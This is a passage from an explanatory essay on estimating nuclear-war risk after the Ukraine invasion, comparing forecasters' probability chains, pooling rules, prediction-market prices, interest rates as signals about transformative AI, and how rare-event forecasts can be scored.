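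The disagreement about escape is mostly a misunderstanding. Scoblic took the question to be about people who stayed until NATO and Russia had exchanged nuclear fire, when everyone else would be trying to leave too. Samotsvety meant readers who would leave earlier, at some agreed warning sign. Scoblic accepted that they would have a better chance, though he doubted how many would follow such a plan or stay away for months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, thought 25 per cent was fair for someone who left when conventional war began and 70 per cent for someone who waited for the first nuclear weapon, so both original numbers could be right.

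The agreement on 78 per cent was also partly luck. Scoblic at first thought the question concerned a single tactical weapon, which he expected to kill about 8 per cent of people in central London. He had to simulate a one-megaton bomb exploding above the city to reach 78 per cent in an online blast simulator. He accepted the higher figure after Samotsvety explained that it had meant any nuclear attack, including one with several strategic weapons. If he had kept to 8 per cent, his total would have been about 38 micromorts, and the two chains would have seemed to agree.

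Samotsvety replied that two corrections together closed the gap: the earlier escape, and a lower base rate from a better way of averaging the estimates that Rodríguez had collected. They don't quite close it. Using 25 per cent for escape lowers Scoblic's estimate to 133 micromorts, still slightly above the 112.5 of the most pessimistic of Samotsvety's eight forecasters. The base rate doesn't appear in his multiplication, because he built his first step from the chance of a conventional war. Even if he had lowered that step to 0.067 per cent, the 3.6-fold disagreement about London would remain.

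Zvi built a third chain with more branches. He also put the chance of a conventional war within a year at 5 per cent. He expected NATO troops to stay out of Ukraine in three-quarters of such wars, and put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 5 per cent in those wars and 50 per cent in the rest. He estimated a 23 per cent chance that a first use would lead Russia to attempt a strategic attack, which he got by adding the probabilities of two paths. In one, the West overreacts. In the other, Putin orders a strategic attack unprovoked and his officers obey. After allowing for escape and shelter, he arrived at about 500 micromorts for the year and 100 for the next month, between the other two estimates. He found this reassuring but suspected that he had looked for a reasonable number in the middle.

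In a June article for CNN, Scoblic and Mandel multiplied a 5 per cent chance of conventional war by 95 per cent for Russian nuclear use and 50 per cent for strikes on NATO cities, which gives 2.4 per cent. Scoblic's steps in March imply 0.8 per cent a year for a strike on London. The first step was 5 per cent both times, but the second rose from 25 to 95 per cent because the June article deliberately assumed nearly the worst. Readers who saw only the totals could have concluded that the danger had tripled since March.

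People also mixed up events and time windows, which is easy when each step of a chain has its own. Samotsvety's October post says Scoblic gave 5 per cent to a nuclear exchange within a month, but he gave it to a conventional war within a year. The post then multiplies by his 65 per cent and attributes to him a 3.2 per cent monthly risk to London, almost 50 times what his chain implies. Scoblic and Mandel cite forecasters who gave 0.8 per cent to an attack on London before February 2023. That matches Samotsvety's yearly figure for any NATO–Russia nuclear exchange, while its figures for London come to about 0.14 per cent a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) restates the 24 micromorts a month as 24 a week.

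### From a first use to a world war

In October Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a major nuclear war between the United States and Russia at one in six. He multiplied a 30 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, an 80 per cent chance that NATO would respond with a conventional strike on Russian forces, and a 70 per cent chance that this would then escalate to all-out nuclear war. The product is 16.8 per cent.

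Tegmark reached the 30 per cent by listing how the war could end. He thought Putin would almost certainly not accept defeat without first using a nuclear weapon, since he would probably lose power and perhaps his life. He also thought the West would almost certainly not let Russia keep everything it had annexed. That left compromise or a nuclear strike, and he judged compromise about twice as likely. As with Samotsvety's list of four outcomes for London, a different list could suggest different odds. His 80 per cent relied on strong public statements by NATO leaders, and his 70 per cent on the history of nuclear near misses, which had convinced him that both governments were better at escalating a crisis than at calming one. But those near misses all ended without a war, so they support his view less than he thought.

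The Swift Centre's panel estimated similar steps later that month. It gave a 4.3 per cent chance of a first use by 30 April 2023 and, if that happened, a 5 per cent chance of a US–Russia war that killed at least a million people. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 per cent. Tegmark's estimates were seven times as high for first use and nearly 80 times as high for catastrophe.

The panel did not expect the West to do nothing. Within 90 days of a detonation it gave these probabilities:

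| Event after a first use | Probability |
|---|---|
| Forces of at least one NATO country enter Ukraine or its airspace to fight | 58% |
| The United States strikes Russian military assets outside Russia | 51% |
| NATO countries blockade Kaliningrad, Russia's Baltic outpost | 44% |
| NATO countries sink more than 40 per cent of the Black Sea Fleet | 35% |
| The United States makes a nuclear strike on Russia | 11% |
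| A US–Russia nuclear war kills at least a million people | 5% |

The main disagreement concerns what Russia would do after NATO joined the fighting. If every war that killed a million people followed NATO's entry into Ukraine, the panel's numbers would imply at most a 9 per cent chance of such a war after that entry (5 divided by 58). Tegmark gave 70 per cent to all-out war after a NATO strike. His estimate for the second step was only about 1.4 times the panel's 58 per cent for NATO's entry. One panel member argued that NATO would be wise to leave Russia with something to lose by continuing. Panel members also differed widely among themselves, with estimates from 1 to 90 per cent for NATO's entry into Ukraine and from 0.25 to 10 per cent for a war that killed a million people.

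Part of the sevenfold difference in the first step may come from the time window. The panel considered six months, while Tegmark considered however long the cycle of escalation lasted. At the panel's monthly rate of 0.7 per cent, the risk would take about four years to reach 30 per cent. Tegmark probably didn't mean four years, because he was writing about an "imminent" war and called his estimate a few times higher than those on Metaculus. The contrast is larger still because he was estimating the probability of a much more extreme event. The panel would count a war that killed two million people, but Tegmark meant one that might cause a nuclear winter and kill most people on Earth.

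### How chains go wrong

A chain covers only the paths its author thought of. Tegmark's starts with Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, so it excludes a war that begins with a false alarm. Zvi considered accidents separately but didn't include them in his total. Leaving out a path makes the estimate too low if the other steps are right.

Samotsvety's October forecast shows how much this can matter. Its pooled estimates were 5.3 per cent for nuclear use in Ukraine within a month, 2.5 per cent for nuclear fighting then spreading beyond Ukraine within another month, and 14 per cent for a strike on London within a third. Multiplied together, these give 0.019 per cent. Samotsvety also asked its seven members directly for the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October. The answer was 0.066 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the direct question covered only one month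 and the steps covered up to three.

Nuño Sempere thought a threefold difference was normal for such rare events and trusted the product more than the direct estimate. But a reader of Samotsvety's post went through the individual answers and noticed that four of the seven forecasters had given direct answers between 8 and 48 times the product of their own steps. The reader took this as a sign that they hadn't thought the questions through.

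The criticism is too harsh on two of them, because the product includes only wars that start with nuclear use in Ukraine. Samotsvety had also asked for the chance of a strike on London in October if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The worst offender, at 48 times, had given that 0.125 per cent. This forecaster's full estimate should therefore be

0.02 × 0.0013 × 0.9985 + 0.98 × 0.00125 = 0.00125

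and the direct answer was 0.001251. The forecaster was perfectly consistent and simply thought that most of the danger lay elsewhere. One of the comments that Samotsvety published makes the same argument, that the main risk was an accidental launch after a false alarm.

With the missing path added, the steps of three of the seven forecasters match their direct answers almost exactly. Two others gave direct answers about 40 per cent below what their steps imply, which the shorter deadline can explain. The remaining two are still badly inconsistent, with direct answers five and nine times what their steps imply. Some of the reader's other complaints stand, such as one about a forecaster who put the chance of nuclear fighting spreading beyond Ukraine within a month of a first use at one in 100,000.

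Steps can also share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that leaders can control a nuclear war once it begins. If they can, a weapon hits London 6 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of informed people fail to leave. If they can't, the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. The averages are 18 and 25 per cent, the same as in Samotsvety's March chain, and multiplying them gives 4.5 per cent. But the actual chance that a weapon hits London while an informed person is still there is 6.3 per cent, the average of 0.6 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. The 25 per cent is too low because leaders have probably lost control if a weapon hits London, which raises the chance of still being there to 35 per cent.

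Forecasters can avoid this error by imagining that the earlier steps have happened, but this becomes harder further along the chain. One of Samotsvety's forecasters raised this concern in October, writing that the team could model the present situation to some extent, but that after a nuclear strike diplomacy would already have failed and nobody knew how governments would react.

Small errors grow when forecasters multiply the probabilities of several steps. If two forecasters differ by a factor of two on each of four steps, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 16, which is about the gap between Samotsvety's and Scoblic's estimates in March.

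Multiplying single best guesses can understate the risk, because the average outcome can be far above the typical one. Eli Lifland, one of the March forecasters, wrote a quick model with a range for each step. He gave 0.01 to 0.3 per cent for a nuclear exchange, 10 to 50 per cent for a hit on London, 10 to 60 per cent for failing to escape and 30 to 100 per cent for dying. If these are 90 per cent ranges on a logarithmic scale, the median result is about 16 micromorts, but the mean is about 39. The rare cases in which several steps come out high raise the mean much more than the low cases reduce it. Lifland later thought the range for a nuclear exchange should extend to 1 per cent, which raises the mean to about 110. The mean is the right figure for deciding whether the danger justifies moving.

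The same problem arises if the whole estimate may be wrong. In the comments on Samotsvety's March forecast, Lifland guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance that it was ten times too low and a 5 per cent chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another commenter worked out what this implied. If the published estimate is X, the expected risk is

0.75 × X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X = 7.75X

Almost two-thirds of that comes from the 5 per cent chance of a hundredfold error. Lifland then decided he had doubted the team's work too much. He cut the two chances to about 10 and 0.5 per cent, and thought the estimate should perhaps double.

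His main reason was an argument by Misha Yagudin, a fellow forecaster, that limits how far a crisis can raise the risk above its long-run average. Suppose a crisis had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the danger during it was 100 times the average. Such crises alone would then contribute ten times the average risk, which is impossible. Yagudin thought a reasonable forecaster would have given a serious worsening in Ukraine at least a 10 per cent chance, so the danger could be at most about ten times the average. A critic who had suggested that the forecast might be a hundred times too low accepted this, though he still thought ten times too low was plausible. The argument is sound, but it limits only the ratio of the crisis risk to the average. If the average is wrong, the estimate for the crisis is wrong by the same factor, and forecasters disagreed about the average by a factor of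 ten.

### Combining seven answers

Samotsvety pools its answers with the geometric mean of odds, the rule it also preferred for Rodríguez's estimates. If each probability p has odds of o = p/(1 − p), the rule for n answers is:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O/(1 + O)

Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest answers before pooling the rest. In October its seven members put the probability of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a month at 27, 4, 2, 0.1, 9, 8 and 7 per cent. Without the 27 and the 0.1, the pooled answer is 5.3 per cent. Because the team published the individual answers, readers can try other ways of combining them. One reader who checked the arithmetic found a mistake, which the team corrected on 4 October.

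The table shows the results of four rules for pooling the seven forecasters' answers on nuclear use and on London. The London figures in the third column come from multiplying each forecaster's probabilities for the three steps before pooling, so they cover only the path through Ukraine.

| Pooling rule | Nuclear use in Ukraine | London, from each person's steps | London, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
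| Geometric mean of odds, everyone | 4.0% | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremes dropped | 5.3% | 0.012% | 0.07% |
| Median | 7% | 0.005% | 0.10% |
| Plain average | 8.2% | 0.27% | 0.20% |

For the same set of forecasts, the choice of averaging rule changes the answer for nuclear use by a factor of two. For London, it changes the direct answers by a factor of ten and the answers from multiplying steps by a factor of more than 60. The rule matters more for London because forecasters' answers differ more when the event is rarer, and multiplying steps widens the differences.

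The plain average depends mostly on the highest answers. One forecaster, whose steps imply a 1.6 per cent risk to London, accounts for 87 per cent of the average in the third column. The geometric mean of odds can depend just as heavily on the lowest answers. If the forecaster who gave 0.1 per cent for nuclear use had given 0.001 per cent instead, the plain average would barely change, but the geometric mean of all seven would fall from 4.0 to 2.1 per cent. If the forecaster who gave 27 per cent had given 54, the plain average would rise from 8.2 to 12 per cent and the geometric mean only to 4.6.

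Dropping the highest and lowest answers makes the pooled result less sensitive to both, but removing the one much further from the rest changes the result more. In March the eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of death in London ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. The pooled result was 3.1 micromorts with everyone included and 24 without the extremes. The lowest answer is 240,000 times smaller than 24, enough to cut a geometric mean of eight answers almost fivefold, while the highest would raise it by only about a fifth. Most of the eightfold increase therefore came from leaving out very low answers. The pooled estimate for the first step alone doubled, from 0.034 to 0.067 per cent.

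An extreme answer still affects the pooled result after the team drops it, because it determines which other answers the team keeps. If the forecaster who answered 0.1 per cent had not taken part in October, the team would have dropped the 2 per cent answer as the lowest, and the pooled result would have been 6.7 per cent instead of 5.3. With so few forecasters, replacing one or two can change the result as much as real news does. Only four of the March forecasters took part in October, so the rise in the pooled risk to London from 0.012 to 0.019 per cent is poor evidence that the danger had grown.

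### When each rule makes sense

Suppose one expert gives an event a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 1 per cent, and you have no idea which to trust. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this case to argue for the plain average, which is 5.5 per cent, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2 per cent. The plain average is exactly right if one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be. It also suits decisions about rare disasters, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. If there is an even chance that the forecaster at 27 per cent understands Putin and the one at 0.1 per cent doesn't, a person in Kyiv should act as if the risk is at least 13.5 per cent, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 1.9 per cent.

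The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when every forecaster has considered all the arguments and each answer is partial evidence about the same thing. If forecasters agree on how much a piece of news changes the odds, it also gives the same result whether they pool their forecasts before or after taking the news into account. Suppose two people start with odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10, and both agree that new intelligence triples the odds. The geometric mean is 1 to 100 before the news and 3 to 100 after it, in either order. A plain average of the probabilities gives 12.6 per cent if they pool first and 11.7 per cent if they pool afterwards.

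The plain average, on the other hand, works better for adding up separate paths to the same event. If each forecaster splits the risk to London into wars that start in Ukraine and wars that start elsewhere, the average of the totals equals the sum of the two averages. The geometric mean of odds doesn't have this property. This is another reason that Samotsvety's pooled steps came out lower than its pooled direct answer, even though most of the members were consistent. Adding the team's pooled 0.006 per cent for wars that start elsewhere to the 0.019 per cent gives 0.025 per cent. Adding each person's two paths first and then pooling the totals in the team's usual way gives 0.034 per cent. A group that wants to multiply and add should let each member finish the calculation before it pools the results.

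On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds scored slightly better than the median, which scored slightly better than the plain average. This is evidence for using the geometric mean on ordinary questions, but Metaculus didn't accept answers below 1 per cent on them, so we can't infer from it how the method performs when someone answers one in a hundred million, as one Samotsvety member did about London. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasters answered.

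The median makes sense when some answers may be careless, because it doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are. Dropping the extremes and averaging the rest works for the same reason and uses more of the remaining information. Both rules also discard the forecast of someone whose answer is extreme because she knows something the others don't. A Samotsvety member recalled giving a tied national election a 10 to 20 per cent chance when the crowd was near zero, but he also recalled being badly wrong at times when he disagreed with a crowd.

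Asking forecasters about their outlying numbers can sometimes show whether those numbers reflect an insight or a mistake, which no formula can do. The reader who checked the October answers suggested asking these forecasters whether they stood by their numbers and why. Samotsvety replied that it had worked like an emergency team and accepted some inconsistency for speed, but that it might run such checks next time. The published numbers were already enough to explain why one forecaster's direct answer was 48 times the product of the steps.

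## What market prices could show

Prediction markets combine people's opinions without anyone having to choose a pooling rule, and traders with careless opinions lose money. For example, Struct's *Will Russia use a nuclear weapon by June 30?*, a trading record from the prediction market Polymarket, shows one trader paying 3 cents for three "Yes" shares and another paying $2.97 for the three matching "No" shares. The combined $3 would go to the holder of the "Yes" shares if Russia used a nuclear weapon by 30 June 2023, and otherwise to the holder of the "No" shares.

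Suppose "Yes" costs 6 cents. Someone who thinks nuclear use has a 10 per cent chance buys "Yes", and someone who thinks it has a 2 per cent chance buys "No" for 94 cents. Buying "Yes" raises the price of "Yes" and buying "No" lowers it, until the two sides balance. People therefore read 6 cents as a 6 per cent chance, but several things besides traders' beliefs can move the price.

### The Polymarket contract of autumn 2022

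*Crypto Predictions Site Polymarket Taking Bets* (Wang, 2022), published by CoinDesk on 19 October, described the contract. "Yes" paid out if Russia detonated a nuclear device "in an offensive capacity" by the end of 2022. A test didn't count, and either Russia had to claim the detonation or most people had to accept that it was Russian. Polymarket called the contract "a public good". Americans couldn't trade it, because a US regulator had fined the company $1.4 million earlier that year for operating without registration.

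The price was 6 cents, the same price a reader had quoted under Samotsvety's October post. Another article from that month, *Will Russia use nuclear weapons?*, gives payouts after fees of $18.97 on a dollar bet on "Yes" and $1.04 on a dollar bet on "No". Betting on "Yes" therefore made sense only for someone who put the probability above 5.3 per cent, and betting on "No" only for someone who put it below 3.8 per cent. Wang gives no trading volume, and the reader said only that liquidity was good. The successor contract, which ran to June 2023, attracted 70 traders and $74,000. With so few traders, one or two determined buyers can move the price.

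### Why 6 cents need not mean 6 per cent

Betting against an unlikely event earns little, so small fees matter. Two readers of Samotsvety's post discussed paying 2 or 3 per cent to convert ordinary money into the digital currency that Polymarket used. Suppose a trader pays 2 per cent each way and bets $100 on "No" at 94 cents, a price that implies a 6 per cent chance of nuclear use. If Russia uses no nuclear weapon, she gets back $102.17, so she should bet only if she puts the chance of nuclear use below 2.1 per cent. At 3 per cent each way, she would make only ten cents if she won. Some traders could convert for free, and regular ones could spread the cost over many bets, but an occasional trader who thought 6 per cent was far too high had little reason to place a bet that would lower it.

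Waiting for a contract to pay out also costs money. If a trader can safely earn 1 per cent elsewhere before the deadline, she won't pay more than 99 cents for "No", even if nuclear use is impossible, which leaves "Yes" at 1 cent. In the last recorded trades of the June 2023 contract, one trader sold 7,500 "No" shares at 99 cents, giving up $75 to get the money back early. The sale doesn't show that anyone still saw a 1 per cent risk.

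People who bet on horse races tend to overpay for longshots, and a share that might return almost 17 times its price has the same appeal. Normally other traders would profit by betting against the overpriced share, but here they faced the costs just described, and Americans were not allowed to trade.

Traders also have to guess how the operator will settle the contract. The full terms counted an offensive detonation "whether deliberate or accidental", but it is hard to say what an accidental offensive detonation would be. Traders might also have disputed whether a warning shot over the Black Sea counted. If Russia had denied responsibility, settlement would have depended on "credible reporting", which gives bettors a reason to pressure reporters. Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026) describes a journalist who received messages giving him 90 minutes to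 "update the lie" after his accurate story threatened millions of dollars in bets.

Settlement rules can make a price meaningless as a probability. Struct's page also lists a contract on whether Jesus Christ will return before the video game Grand Theft Auto VI is released, with "No" at 51 cents after $11.7 million of trading. Traders presumably did not put the chance of his return at 49 per cent. The most likely explanation for the price is a rule that pays each side 50 cents if neither event happens by some deadline.

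### The worth of a dollar after a nuclear strike

A dollar may be worth more or less to a trader after a nuclear strike than it would be otherwise. Call its relative worth v. A trader who gives nuclear use a probability p and buys "Yes" gains 1 − price if it happens, in dollars worth v each. If it doesn't happen, she loses the price, in ordinary dollars. She breaks even when

p × v × (1 − price) = (1 − p) × price

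which gives

price = p × v / (p × v + 1 − p)

If traders value a dollar equally whether or not nuclear weapons are used, v is 1 and the price equals the probability. Suppose instead they think nuclear use is 10 per cent likely but expect to value a dollar half as much afterwards, because they might die, banks might close, or Polymarket might not pay. Then v is 0.5 and the price is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 cents. Hedgers can push the price above the probability. A hotel owner in Warsaw, for example, would lose most of her guests after a strike on Ukraine, so she would need money badly. If such people dominate the trading, v might be 2, and a 5 per cent probability would give a price of 9.5 cents.

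For the October contract, v depended on what traders expected to follow a first use. The Swift Centre's panel thought a first use had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a US–Russia war that killed at least a million people. If traders agreed, and expected a dollar to be worthless in that war but to keep its value otherwise, v was 0.95 and a price of 6 cents meant a probability of 6.3 per cent. Max Tegmark's estimates imply a 56 per cent chance of all-out war after a first use. If traders agreed with him, v was 0.44 and the same price meant a probability of 12.7 per cent. A contract on all-out war would have a v close to zero, so its price would be close to zero however likely the war was.

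### Newer nuclear contracts

Later contracts have attracted more money. Struct's *Will Russia use a nuclear weapon in 2024?* records $4 million of trading by 3,936 people on a contract with almost the same terms as in 2022. The higher volume helps with thin trading, but not with the other problems.

Struct's *Will Russia test a nuclear weapon by March 31 2026?* shows how hard it can be to settle a market. An unclaimed test could count if credible reporting clearly attributed it to Russia. The rules give the 1979 "Vela incident" as an example of an unclaimed test, but there is still no official agreement about what caused the double flash that an American satellite detected over the southern ocean. A trader who correctly bet that Russia would test a weapon could therefore lose money if the test were never clearly attributed.

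Polymarket also offered a contract on a nuclear detonation anywhere in the world before 2027. Its price reached 25 per cent, according to Holistic News' *Betting on the Apocalypse*. Polymarket's similar contract for 2023 had counted tests and accidents, and if this one did too, much of the 25 per cent may have reflected fear of a test. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that the company removed the contract after a few hours and close to a million dollars of trading, and also took down the public record.

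### Staying in shares before the apocalypse

In early March 2022, Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research put the chance of a "civilization-ending global nuclear war" within 12 months at 10 per cent, though he said the margin of error was huge. The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed* reports that he also advised clients to stay "bullish on stocks". His estimate converts to 0.9 per cent a month, 13 times the probability Samotsvety gave that month to a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia that killed at least one person.

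The advice is sensible if war would make shares and bonds equally worthless. If shares will return 8 per cent and bonds 3 per cent without a war, shares are the better choice whether the chance of war is 1 per cent or 90. MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon* retells a story from the Cuban missile crisis, in which a more experienced trader told the young Art Cashin to buy if he heard that missiles were flying, because if the news was true the trade would never go through. Berezin expected a "freak-out moment" that would let investors buy cheaply, and pointed to a spike in searches for "nuclear war" and a run on anti-radiation pills.

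In a Project Syndicate commentary responding to Berezin, the economist Willem Buiter agreed that nobody can hedge against Armageddon. But he argued that the advice to hold assets that will rise if war is avoided helps only investors who know which assets those are. He also thought share prices might already be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble".

Both men have a point. Berezin was comparing one investment with another, but an investor can also spend the money. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, a lender who would normally accept 3 per cent interest needs about 14 per cent to expect the same return (1.03/0.9 = 1.144). If many people had believed Berezin's 10 per cent estimate, they should therefore have saved less, and both share and bond prices should have fallen.

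This is also why comparing share prices with bond prices reveals nothing about the risk of extinction. If two assets pay out on the same date and extinction before then has probability p, each price contains the factor 1 − p, which cancels when you divide one by the other. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) proves a general version of this. A higher risk of extinction could lower share prices overall, but they also depend on expected profits and much else. According to The Week, American shares rarely cost more than 18 times earnings during the Cold War and have rarely cost less since, though this may be a coincidence.

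### Interest rates as evidence about AI

The trade-off between spending and saving appears most directly in the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this rate should rise if investors expect AI either to make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year or to cause human extinction. People who expect to be far richer or to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

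The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, σ measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including the chance of dying. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31. In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong.

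A bet that interest rates will rise avoids one defect of a doomsday contract because it pays out when other investors become worried, while money is still useful. The bettor gets nothing if the catastrophe comes before that happens.

There is reasonable evidence for the growth half of the argument. In four countries with inflation-linked bonds, higher real interest rates preceded faster growth, although the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together. The extinction half has almost no direct evidence. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. They also mention a few papers showing that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less.

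The 31 per cent figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years, or about 0.35 per cent a year, adds about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 10 per cent chance of unlimited abundance adds about the same, because at most it makes the bond's payment worthless to its owner in one future out of ten. A 50 per cent chance of either outcome would add about 2.3 points. Low rates in 2022 were therefore good evidence that investors didn't confidently expect a transformation soon, but poor evidence that they gave it less than a 10 per cent chance.

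Uncertainty and the risk of a disaster that people expect to survive also lower interest rates, because both make people save more as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter infer expected long-term growth of about 7 per cent, with substantial risk, and calculate that this would raise the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI mainly creates new kinds of goods, people may still value an extra dollar highly when they are rich.

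Real rates have risen since the essay. Interviewed on 31 March for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year rate was 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He still thought investors weren't confidently expecting 30 per cent growth within the next decade or two, and said that a rise to 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. The 10-year real rate was also 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. It had reached 2.91 per cent by 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

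The rise has plenty of other explanations. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps after the 2025 tariffs and the start of the US–Iran war, and CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* cites fears that inflation would force the Federal Reserve to raise rates. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan thinks bond investors may be responding to the AI investment boom. That would be an effect of AI, but companies borrowing to build data centres can push up rates without anyone expecting explosive growth or extinction.

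Studies of AI news make the argument harder to apply. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around them, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In their simplest model, the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty releases would have lowered it by about 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 3 per cent. That is hard to believe, because investors were accepting real rates below 2 per cent in 2022.

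Other explanations don't require investors to have become less hopeful or less afraid. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would increase tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government bonds safer and lowers their yields. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell after companies released closed models and rose after they released models anyone could download. An average over all releases could hide both effects.

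Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss a belief about AI that spread gradually between releases.

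Even if AI explained the whole rise in the 10-year rate since 2022, an investor couldn't use the formula to tell which future others expected. With σ = 1, an increase of 1.3 percentage points is equally consistent with expected growth that is 1.3 points faster and with a new 12 per cent chance of extinction within ten years.

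## What the absence of a nuclear strike says about the forecasters

The deadlines passed without a nuclear strike, which favours the forecasters who gave low probabilities, but only by a tiny amount. Zvi was therefore nearly correct when he wrote in advance, in the spring of 2022, that scoring rules and wagers were "essentially useless here" and that saying "I was right" would be meaningless.

### Scoring one quiet outcome

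The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Without a strike, a forecaster who put the chance at 5 per cent scores 0.0025, and one who put it at 16 per cent scores 0.0256. If Russia had used a nuclear weapon, they would have scored 0.9025 and 0.7056.

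Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is 16 per cent expects her best score from saying 16 per cent. But when a single question ends in "no", lower forecasts always score better, and a forecast of zero scores perfectly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative scored the 129 people who answered INFER's question about October 2022. Russia neither tested nor used a nuclear weapon that month, so the people who had stayed near zero scored best, whatever their reasons.

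The Bayes factor is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability a rival gave it. The 5 per cent forecaster gave no strike a 95 per cent chance and the 16 per cent forecaster gave it 84 per cent, so the Bayes factor is 0.95/0.84, or 1.13. Someone who had considered the two equally credible should now put the probability that the lower forecaster is better at 53 per cent. A strike would have favoured the 16 per cent forecaster by a factor of 0.16/0.05, or 3.2.

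The number of crises without a nuclear strike needed to favour one forecaster over another by 20 to 1 is the logarithm of 20 divided by the logarithm of the Bayes factor for one such crisis. The table lists this number for several pairs of forecasts.

| Lower and higher forecast | Factor for the lower one if nothing happens | Factor for the higher one if it happens | Quiet cases needed for 20 to 1 |
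|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 16% | 1.13 | 3.2 | 25 |
| Metaculus users' 7% and the former US official's 20% | 1.16 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Lowest and highest Samotsvety members for one year, 0.5% and 42% | 1.7 | 84 | 6 |
| 1% and 2% | 1.01 | 2 | About 300 |
| Samotsvety's March figure of 0.067% for a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month, and 0.10% | 1.0003 | 1.5 | About 9,000 |

The last row would take about 750 years of quiet months. Even the 25 crises in the first row are unlikely to occur soon, because they have to be independent and equally dangerous. Six more months of the same war under the same president would not count as six new crises. If 5 per cent is exactly right, the chance that 25 crises in a row will pass without a strike is only 28 per cent. A single strike would cancel the evidence from nine or ten quiet crises.

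The table leaves out the US estimate of 50 per cent, because the collapse it depended on never happened.

A run of successes can also make a bad forecaster look good. Gregory Lewis, who took part in Samotsvety's March forecast, gives an example in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023). A crowd correctly gives 90 per cent to each of ten events, and one person gives 99 per cent to each. Nine happen. She was closer to the outcome than the crowd nine times out of ten, but her Brier score is worse, at 0.196 against 0.180. (Lewis adds up the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles both numbers.) Similarly, someone who gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance when 10 per cent is right will look better than everyone else until the first disaster happens.

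### Whether skill carries over to rare events

Nuclear strikes are too rare to give forecasters a track record, so people judge them by their records on other questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that superforecasters won the IARPA tournament on more than 400 questions, with Brier scores 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of the control group, the rival teams and a market of intelligence analysts with classified information. But the organisers had chosen questions about outcomes that experts thought 10 to 90 per cent likely. Nobody had tested the same people on remote catastrophes, and Tetlock and colleagues expected the superforecasters' advantage to shrink towards zero as events became rarer, though they did not know how quickly.

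Even if forecasters' skill carried over in full to rare events, it would help less there. Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate that a superforecaster who sounds the alarm for half of the events that happen also sounds it for 16 per cent of those that don't, compared with 31 per cent for an ordinary forecaster. If half of all events happen, an event has a 76 per cent chance of happening when the superforecaster sounds the alarm and a 62 per cent chance when the ordinary forecaster does. If only one event in 100 happens, those chances fall to about 3 and 1.6 per cent, so about 97 per cent of the superforecaster's alarms are false.

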